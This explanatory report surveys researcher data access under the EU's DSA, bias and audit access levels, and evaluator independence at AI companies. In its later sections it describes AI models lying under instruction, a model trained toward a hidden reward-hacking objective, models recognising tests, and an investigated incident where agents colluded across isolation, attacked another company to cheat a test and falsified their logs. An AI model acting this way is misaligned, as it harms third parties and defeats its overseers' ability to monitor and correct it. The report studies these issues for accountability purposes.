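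The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which contains the detailed rules for Article 40(4), gives examples of what researchers can request. They include what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of experiments a company ran before releasing a feature. Such records describe what an AI system did with real people, and researchers could not get them by querying the system or inspecting its parameters.

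### Asking X for public posts

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a nonprofit in Berlin, wanted to look for foreign manipulation and coordinated fake accounts on X around Hungary's election in April 2026. It asked to download public posts from 1 January to 30 June in bulk through X's API, but X refused.

Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) work for DRI and for the legal group that supported its lawsuit, so *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* tells the story from the researchers' side. DRI had already sued X once, over data on elections in Germany, and lost because it waited too long. German courts grant urgent orders only to applicants who act quickly, usually within a month or two. This time DRI set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

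A regional court in Berlin dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. X's EU base is in Ireland, where few researchers could afford to sue. DRI appealed, and on 17 February 2026 Berlin's Higher Regional Court accepted the case by treating the refusal of data as a tort, a civil wrong that victims can often take to a court near home. X argued that only individuals can be "researchers", that DRI was an activist organisation, and that DRI's data protection was inadequate, but didn't explain how it was inadequate. The court rejected all three arguments and ordered X to provide the data until 30 June, with no quota.

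Under the ruling, researchers themselves hold the right of access, so they can enforce it without waiting for the Commission. That makes Article 40(12) easier to enforce than most access rules. But the order came less than two months before the vote, and other German courts are free to disagree with it.

### The Commission's decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, its public archive of advertisements was unreliable, and it obstructed researchers. The obstruction accounted for €40 million of the fine.

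The Commission's reasoning became public when a committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision as supposed proof of European censorship. According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), for five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues give 4.7% as X's general acceptance rate, but it covers only that month, and most of the other monthly rates are blacked out in the published decision.

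X told the Commission that three employees reviewed applications part-time, and gave no sign that they knew much about research. X often asked applicants for more information on one point, then rejected them on another. It sometimes took more than a month to respond but expected applicants to reply within two weeks. It also steered rejected applicants toward its paid API, where anyone could pay $5,000 a month for access equivalent to what X offered researchers.

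X refused other requests because it read the law narrowly. Suppose a researcher in the United States collects posts about elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have objected that the researcher was outside the EU, that the study was about what users did rather than how X's systems worked, and that it was not exclusively about Europe. The Commission rejected all three objections. The research has to contribute to understanding risks in the EU, and a comparison with elections elsewhere can do that.

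The Commission's finding on scraping, the automated collection of what a website shows its users, has the widest reach. X had sued researchers, and its terms of service prohibited scraping. The Commission held that such a ban is in "direct contradiction" with Article 40(12). Eligible researchers do not need X's permission first, because waiting for it could cause the "undue delay" that the law forbids. In practice, X can detect and block scrapers, and a blocked researcher then has to show that they qualify.

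X had until mid-April 2026 to propose remedies. Its first proposals were inadequate, according to Samuel's *X's Data Access Remedies* (2026), but the Commission accepted a revised plan in July. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says that X will screen applications faster, provide public data for free, and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. The Commission still accepted the plan, but clarified several points for X to take into account.

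X has until about mid-January 2027, six months in all, to carry out the plan, and must then submit an audit, so it is too early to say whether researchers are better off. Samuel notes that X promised only that eligible researchers would not be "excluded in error", which suggests that the earlier refusals were honest mistakes. Samuel also cites a tracker of applications to X in which nobody had received direct access.

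X is also challenging the decision in the EU's General Court, arguing that the Commission read duties into Article 40(12) that the text does not contain (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-120/26*, 2026). Even if X loses and meets its new deadline, it will have complied more than three years after its duty began. The Commission took two years from opening its investigation to imposing the fine, even though the breach was easy to prove, largely from X's own documents.

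### Asking a regulator for TikTok's internal records

In November 2024 a little-known politician, Călin Georgescu, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. TikTok posts promoting him had drawn 120 million views, according to an Ars Technica report, *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how they and a colleague, working at two Dutch universities, tried to study the role of paid influencers and political live streams in the election.

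They asked for public posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably provide, and for material that no outsider can see, including how often people shared videos outside TikTok, which content users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They sent the application to the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's data access portal opened. The Dutch regulator could only give an opinion, because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland and the Irish regulator had to decide. Under the regulation, it had 80 working days to do so.

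The answer, on 19 February 2026, was that the application had failed on five of seven points. The researchers were full-time university employees, but they had not proved that they worked at a research organisation because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had also said too little about their independence from commercial interests, their data security, why they needed these data for these dates, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information.

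If they had succeeded, the Irish regulator would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request", a formal demand that specifies the data, the dates and the conditions of access. TikTok could then have asked for changes within 15 days, but only on the grounds that it did not have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation, which it must pay for and which does not bind the regulator. If everyone used all the time allowed, the data would arrive almost eight months after the application. Researchers could still study an election with data that late, but they could not use this route to warn of manipulation during the campaign.

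Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves more than the regulator. They prepared the application like a grant proposal, but it needed the care of a legal filing, with university lawyers and security staff involved from the start. They also think a heavy burden of proof is appropriate for data this sensitive. It may be, but a large university can meet that burden much more easily than a nonprofit with three employees.

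Far fewer researchers have applied for data than regulators had reason to expect. Before applications opened, the Irish regulator asked researchers about their plans in its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next* reports that 103 of the respondents planned a total of 602 applications in the first year. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after applications opened. The roundtable was meant to prepare platforms for regulators' first requests, which suggests that no platform had yet received one. The law firm Matheson was also still waiting for the Irish regulator's first reasoned request when it published *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*,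 no later than June 2026.

One of the earliest applications concerned generative AI. AlgorithmWatch asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many read only Google's AI-written summary (*Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*). Google's internal records could settle that question, but outsiders can only estimate the answer. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch is already using this access, but AlgorithmWatch itself describes only an application.

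### Gaps in the data that companies supply

Researchers who get access still have to check whether the data are complete. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a test of Instagram's and TikTok's research APIs. They set up accounts that posed as ordinary users during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, and recorded every post the apps recommended. Then they requested the same posts through the APIs.

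Instagram's API left out 49.35% of the posts only because the accounts that published them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was roughly double for political posts. Researchers never received stories and live streams, which disappear after a day, because the APIs can take up to four days to collect new content.

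The posts that researchers did receive lacked much of their detail. TikTok sends a user's browser 186 pieces of information with a post, but gives researchers 32. Many of the missing items concern the platform's own decisions, such as moderation labels, marks of AI-generated content and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach. Researchers can therefore study users' behavior far better than the recommendation system's, even though that system is the reason for the access rule. Even if X approved every applicant within a day, it could still supply data with similar gaps.

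A well-known failure at Facebook had a similar cause. Social Science One, a partnership the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily founded in 2018, arranged for Facebook to share data on the web links its users viewed and shared. Facebook released the main dataset in February 2020. In September 2021 Davey Alba reported in the *New York Times* that the dataset covered only about half of Facebook's American users, those whose activity revealed a political leaning. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed the discrepancy by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook had published.

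Suppose politically active users see ten political links a week, everyone else sees two, and the groups are the same size. The average is six, but a dataset that omits everyone else gives ten, and more data of the same kind would not correct it. Facebook apologised for the omission and called it a technical error. By then, researchers had been working with the data for a year and a half.

Under Article 40(4), companies must supply codebooks and change logs along with the data. These explain what each column means, but they may not show that half the rows are missing. Giglietto needed a second source to discover that, as did Bekavac and Palmieri. Legal protection for scraping therefore helps even researchers with official access, because it lets them collect data to compare with the official data.

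### Privacy and misuse

Companies' worries about researchers have a precedent. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic, used a personality quiz to collect data on as many as 87 million Facebook users and passed data to a political consultancy. In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok and Meta had made public data too hard to get. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law, and Meta denied that it had broken the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

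TikTok's objection is strongest for internal data, which can include the complete viewing history of people who never posted anything, but these data also have the strictest safeguards. Applicants must identify a legal basis under privacy law and assess the risks, and the regulator can consult the privacy authorities. The regulator can also require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers use individual logins and the operator records their access. Someone in Kogan's position would have to declare any commercial interest and might never get a copy of the data to pass on. The delegated regulation also states that Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation to share, which gives companies a basis in privacy law for sharing the data.

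The objection is weaker for public data. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X could not credibly call the data too sensitive for researchers while selling the same access to anyone who would pay. That refutes X's excuse, but it does not show that the data are harmless. People who delete a post may not want a university to keep a copy, and no regulator vets researchers who use Article 40(12).

Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that the safeguards will often prevent researchers from sharing such data outside their team, so peer reviewers and other outsiders could not check the results.

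### The annual audits

Article 37 of the DSA also requires every very large service to pay for an independent audit of its compliance each year. The company selects the auditor, but the auditor cannot have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot take a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor recommends improvements, and the company has a month to report how it will carry them out or why it will not.

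Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, says the audits improve transparency but notes that companies choose their own auditors. Bekavac and Palmieri are more critical of the first reports, finding that auditors examining how companies manage systemic risks mostly checked whether procedures existed. X received what they call the only critical report of the first cycle, and then changed its auditor. That is one case, and companies change auditors for many reasons, but the conditions in Article 37 would not stop a company from dropping an auditor because of its findings.

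An auditor of X's new data access arrangements could likewise confirm only that X has an application form, charges no fee and has rewritten its terms. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to repeat their test, which compares what users see with what the API supplies. The law sets no minimum share of posts that an API must return. If it required 95%, for example, Article 40(12) would contain an outcome rule, and Instagram's figure would be clear evidence of a breach.

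### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to comply with the extra duties. From then on, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo annual audits and answer data requests under Article 40.

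The DSA has no category for large AI services, according to a conference talk summarized in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), so the Commission had to fit ChatGPT into an existing one. ChatGPT's web search function alone had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Before the Commission designated ChatGPT, a Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is into X (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

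It is less clear which parts of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine read the designation as applying to the search function, though it does not appear to separate that function from the rest of the product. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messaging. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function could count as one. Olaizola Rosenblat adds that ChatGPT automatically selects which questions to answer with a web search. On a narrow reading, the rules could therefore cover only some of the answers in a conversation.

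Suppose a researcher wants to know how often ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice. If ChatGPT looked the advice up online, the researcher has a good case for requesting records. If the model answered from its training alone, the request depends on the argument about related systems. The public route will probably help little in either case, because ChatGPT answers users in private conversations and hardly any of its output is publicly accessible. Most serious research on it would have to go through Article 40(4), with the paperwork that stopped Goanta and Iamnitchi.

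### Legal protection for people who test models

Article 40 gives researchers data, but some questions about AI can only be answered by experiment. A tester may need to try thousands of prompts to see whether a model will explain how to build a weapon. This looks the same to the company as an attempt to build one. Its terms of service usually forbid both, so it can suspend the tester's account or sue.

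In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two commitments to people who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue them. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect them from losing their accounts. To keep out impostors, companies could let universities or other independent bodies approve testers in advance, or offer a fair appeal to those they suspend. Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

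The legal promise follows an established practice in computer security, where many companies invite outsiders to look for flaws and promise not to sue them. The technical promise probably matters more from day to day, because a company can suspend an account in seconds at no expense. X's action plan includes only the legal promise. X will no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping, but Bekavac and Palmieri warn that it has not promised to stop blocking them by technical means.

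A voluntary safe harbour is limited because the company decides who is acting in good faith and can withdraw the promise after an embarrassing finding. The promise also does not bind prosecutors or other companies. The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law, but testing a chatbot for bias is not clearly security research. Researchers then sought an exemption from the copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, finding that the main obstacles to the research were companies' account rules and terms of service, which an exemption would leave in place.

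## How much access an auditor needs

Safe harbours protect people who test a model from outside, but they don't entitle anyone to look inside it. Whether an auditor needs to look inside depends on the question. In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), NTIA acknowledged that some evaluations don't require a company's cooperation, but said independent evaluators will sometimes need access to its systems. For example, anyone who can submit enough applications to a credit scorer can compare its decisions for men and women, but would find it much harder to tell that way whether the company is returning false answers.

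### Levels of access

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers call the layers between the input and output "hidden layers" and the numbers those layers produce for a particular input "activations". The levels of access differ in how much of this process is available to an auditor.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it reveals about a credit scorer |
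|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs only | Whether the program approves an applicant |
| Output probabilities, or "grey-box" | How strongly the model favoured each possible output | Whether the approval was narrow or nearly certain |
| White-box | Activations and weights, and sometimes permission to retrain a copy | What the program computed on the way to its decision |
| Outside the model | Documents, training data, internal test results and conversations with staff | Which past loans shaped the program, and which faults its developers knew about |

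An auditor can have some of these kinds of access without the others. Under the AI Act, inspectors start with a provider's documents and data and may never see its code. A chatbot's customers can query it without seeing any of the provider's documents.

In early 2024, most outside audits of leading models were black-box, meaning that testers could only submit prompts and see the responses. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that this was not enough. Black-box testers have to guess which prompts will make a model misbehave. With the weights, they can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, or briefly retrain a copy to see whether a dangerous ability was hidden rather than absent. Documents and internal test results help them decide where to look. The paper also recommended that auditors state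 what access they had, because a clean result from a black-box test rules out less than one from a test with fuller access.

Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum. It works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access, and they considered its results faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. But lawmakers also need to know how much each level of access improves an audit, and whether something less contentious would suffice.

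### Comparing access with queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much access an auditor needs in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* In their experiments, a small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor. The researchers train it on cases where they know the right answer and score it on new ones. They vary how deep the probe's access to the audited model goes, how many queries or transcripts it gets, and how much computing power it has, measured by its number of parameters.

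They train and score probes at every combination of the three, then draw lines connecting combinations with equal scores, like contour lines on a map. If a probe with deep access and few queries scores the same as one with shallow access and many queries, an auditor could make up for shallow access with more queries. The scores are a lower bound on what each combination allows, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

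The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The hiring tool described earlier selected 30% of men and 21% of women, so the gap is 0.09. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and deliberately made some fairer than others. For each estimate, the probe received 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, and the model's responses.

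They scored the probe by mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimate and the true gap, whether the estimate is too high or too low. If a probe estimates 0.14 for the hiring tool and 0.17 for another tool whose true gap is 0.20, its errors are 0.05 and 0.03, and the mean absolute error is 0.04.

More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 or more parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An error of 0.10 is bigger than the hiring tool's gap, so the number of queries can determine whether an audit finds anything.

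Even a black-box auditor can estimate the gap, because it is defined by the model's outputs. The main difficulty is sampling error. If an auditor submits 50 randomly chosen men and 50 women to the hiring tool, chance will typically move the measured gap by about 0.09 in either direction. With 1,000 of each, it moves by about 0.02. A law against biased hiring tools would therefore be more effective if it guaranteed auditors thousands of queries than if it demanded the weights. The auditor would still need realistic applicants to submit, which the experiment supplied but a real employer might not.

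### Catching a company that fakes its answers

In the second task, the company cheats by returning the model's response to a different application from the one the auditor submitted. To make this hard to detect, Goyal and colleagues chose a substitute that was as similar as possible to the real application but received the opposite decision with about the same confidence. They used 1,500 small classifiers, and the probe had to distinguish the honest responses from the substituted ones.

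The score here is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a detector gives every response a suspicion score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false response gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries it had or how large it was. A "no" looks the same whichever application produced it. On average, access to the model's confidence added 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, the first hidden layer added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains details of the application that later layers discard. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

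Those gains bring the average to about 0.69, well short of proof that a company cheated. The average includes the weakest probes, but the probe also had about 1,050 other models to learn from, with every false response labelled. A real auditor would rarely have such data. The result also qualifies Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are faithful to the system's behaviour, because that claim holds only if the answers come from the system that customers use.

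An auditor can also catch a dishonest company by secretly collecting the system's answers as an ordinary customer and comparing them with what the company supplies, as researchers did with the Instagram and TikTok data. This works for a public chatbot, but not for a credit scorer that only banks can use. If an access rule gives the auditor only the predictions of such a system, the auditor has to trust that the company supplied them honestly.

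### Detecting lies

The third task used real language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. An existing dataset, Liars' Bench, contains records of these models answering whether a statement is true. In some records, the model had instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such an instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

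| Transcripts | Hidden layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer thus helped slightly more than a 30-fold increase in transcripts. But the difference between 0.90 and 0.92 is small, so an auditor denied access to the hidden layers can recover most of the loss with enough data. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

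The benefit of more access varied by model. Using only the text of replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. On Mistral's model, deeper layers kept improving the score, and extra data could make up for missing layers. A legal access requirement based on tests of Gemma would have been too weak for Mistral's model.

When lies are rare, even a detector that scores 0.98 can flag more honest replies than lies. It might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. Among 10,000 replies containing 100 lies, it would then flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies, and someone would have to sort through them.

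The probes also did badly on kinds of lie missing from their training. The researchers tried three, including one in which the model denies knowing something when a user says they intend harm. With the most data and the deepest access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, the scores for the Llama and Mistral models were no better than guessing. More data often made the results on new lies slightly worse, and more access did the same on some kinds of lie.

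This is probably because every lie in the training data followed an instruction to deceive, so the probe may partly have learned to detect the effects of that instruction. On Llama, the score fell least for the new kind of lie that could also follow such an instruction. Auditors of frontier models will often be looking for deception that nobody asked for or has catalogued. An access rule can give them the activations, but they would still need a better detector than this one.

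These experiments are better for giving lawmakers a rough order of priorities than for calculating how much of one resource can replace another. The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five inputs and are tiny compared with commercial systems. The language models in the third are real but much smaller than today's frontier models, and the lies come from a benchmark. The paper's contour charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, so the results look better than those of a typical run. The main conclusion is still plausible because it has a simple explanation in each case: an auditor needs access to the part of the system where the evidence is, and enough data to distinguish the evidence from noise.

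### A hidden objective

Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 "auditing game" in which access appeared to matter more. Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was to get high scores from the automated scorer used in its training by exploiting the scorer's known errors. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

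That supports Casper and colleagues, though a contest between four teams is a small experiment. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game which it needed. That matters to lawmakers because a company might let an auditor search its training data under supervision but refuse to open the model itself. The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, since the organisers knew there was something to find.

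Frontier models often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates these models, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a deceptive model could behave well during a test and differently in use.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. It sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the investigators found and the terms on which they worked.

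The investigators concluded that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to cheat on a test OpenAI was giving them, and they went ahead despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained some false entries, all minor as far as the investigators could tell. This is a new problem for anyone relying on an input rule, because the system under investigation had altered some of the logs.

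OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what happened, and in what order
- how the agents reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal what they did
- how they collaborated
- whether the nature of the test contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question. The question was reasonable, but the agreement left out others at least as important. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another breach. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, although by its own account agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

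The inquiry was planned for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received a broader set of 1,196, some of which they had already seen. Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" with the fuller data (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). If the inquiry had ended on schedule, the investigators would have published a less accurate account, and readers would have had no way to know.

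The investigators also needed computing power to get through the amount of material. Most of the records were extremely long, so the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have AI agents read them. METR said the work would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI. The agents reading the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found several mistakes in the model's work, expected that others remained, and could not rule out that the model had misled its investigators.

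The investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased system that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the breach, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just helped to hack another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the model under different conditions. Rerunning it is the obvious way to find out whether it would have done something worse, a question the agreement also excluded.

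OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others, and it removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether the redactions mattered. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This arrangement is useful because readers, who can't see what was removed, know that the people who did see it considered the omissions minor.

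Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers but objected that it "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". No law required OpenAI to give outsiders access, and the breach did not trigger California's duty to report incidents. For a voluntary inquiry, it achieved a lot. OpenAI supplied more data when the investigators found gaps, and nine of its researchers answered their questions in some depth. But every improvement depended on OpenAI's consent, which is the main difference between this inquiry and an access rule.

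### Trade secrets

AI companies have good reasons to limit access. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product and can remove its safeguards. Records of how a company trained a model could save a competitor months of work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors, so the company cannot simply publish it.

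Secure access can deal with much of the first danger. Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards in 2024. For example, an auditor could work in a controlled room at the company, or send an analysis for the company's computers to run and receive only the results. Either way, the weights stay at the company. The lie-detection results suggest another compromise, since nearly all the benefit came from one hidden layer. A company could supply that layer's activations for an agreed set of conversations and withhold everything else.

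No arrangement removes the risk entirely. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can use even ordinary query access to infer features of a model, extract some of its training data or train an imitation. But a company that sells this access to millions of customers already accepts those risks, so it would be odd to refuse the same access to a few auditors under contract.

It is harder to protect what an auditor remembers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that AI companies worry that evaluators working inside them could take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion in October 2026 included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

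Both measures would make audits worse. Employees are less likely to speak frankly about a safety problem with a colleague listening. If the second measure covered whole organisations, it would divide the few qualified evaluators between the companies, and no one could compare one company's practices with another's. A ban on individual evaluators moving straight from one company to its rival would protect most of the same secrets with less harm to audits.

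The hardest disputes are over information that is both commercially valuable and necessary to judge a model's risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. In the OpenAI inquiry, for example, details of how the company trained its main model would interest competitors, but they might also explain why the model's agents behaved as they did. A company that alone decides what counts as a secret can withhold that kind of explanation. Someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a court, could read the disputed passage and decide, much as the Irish regulator does when a platform objects to a researcher's request under the DSA.

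### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies said they would let outside evaluators work inside their firms. These evaluators could catch problems that tests of finished models miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is sound. The main model in the breach was never meant for release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

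More than 100 researchers and others, including Casper and Ho, signed a letter on what such evaluations need to be credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to choose independent evaluators who keep full editorial control, and to bring in several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and such findings should not put evaluators' funding at risk. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only specific interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. OpenAI's right to remove anything non-public from the METR report was much broader.

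Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. Yet according to the two people Reuters interviewed, both companies sought strict control over publication until at least 5 October. Stan (2026) summarises the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new ones while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

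On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. No law defines that level of access, so a company that falls short of it faces only criticism.

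Working inside a company also makes it harder to stay independent of it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, leaves large gaps. The standard's employment check does not cover an evaluator's recent jobs at the company, past consulting for it, or a job offer still under discussion. A waiting period and fuller disclosure would close those gaps fairly easily.

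Bak-Coleman's other objection is harder to answer. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even without any payment or job offer. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it says in its report that it depends on good relationships with companies and was aware that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This doesn't discredit the report, but it shows that an evaluator can refuse payment and still not be fully independent.

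A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, because a company could not keep evaluators out after a bad report. It would work best if someone other than the company chose the evaluators. The European Commission can already demand access to general-purpose models and appoint its own experts to evaluate them. A draft bill in the US Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

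## Mandatory bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City requires employers that use AI to screen job applicants to accept an audit, at least on paper, whereas METR could look inside OpenAI only with the company's permission. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms, and it requires little else.

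### What employers have to do

An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The definition quoted by CIO Dive covers software based on machine learning, statistics or AI if it produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

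The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this last phrase in its *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a manager's judgement.

An employer that bases its hiring decisions 40% on a résumé scorer's output, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample needs an audit, but one that uses the same scorer and gives all three equal weight doesn't. Each employer judges for itself which case applies, and an applicant who disagrees has no formal way to challenge that judgment.

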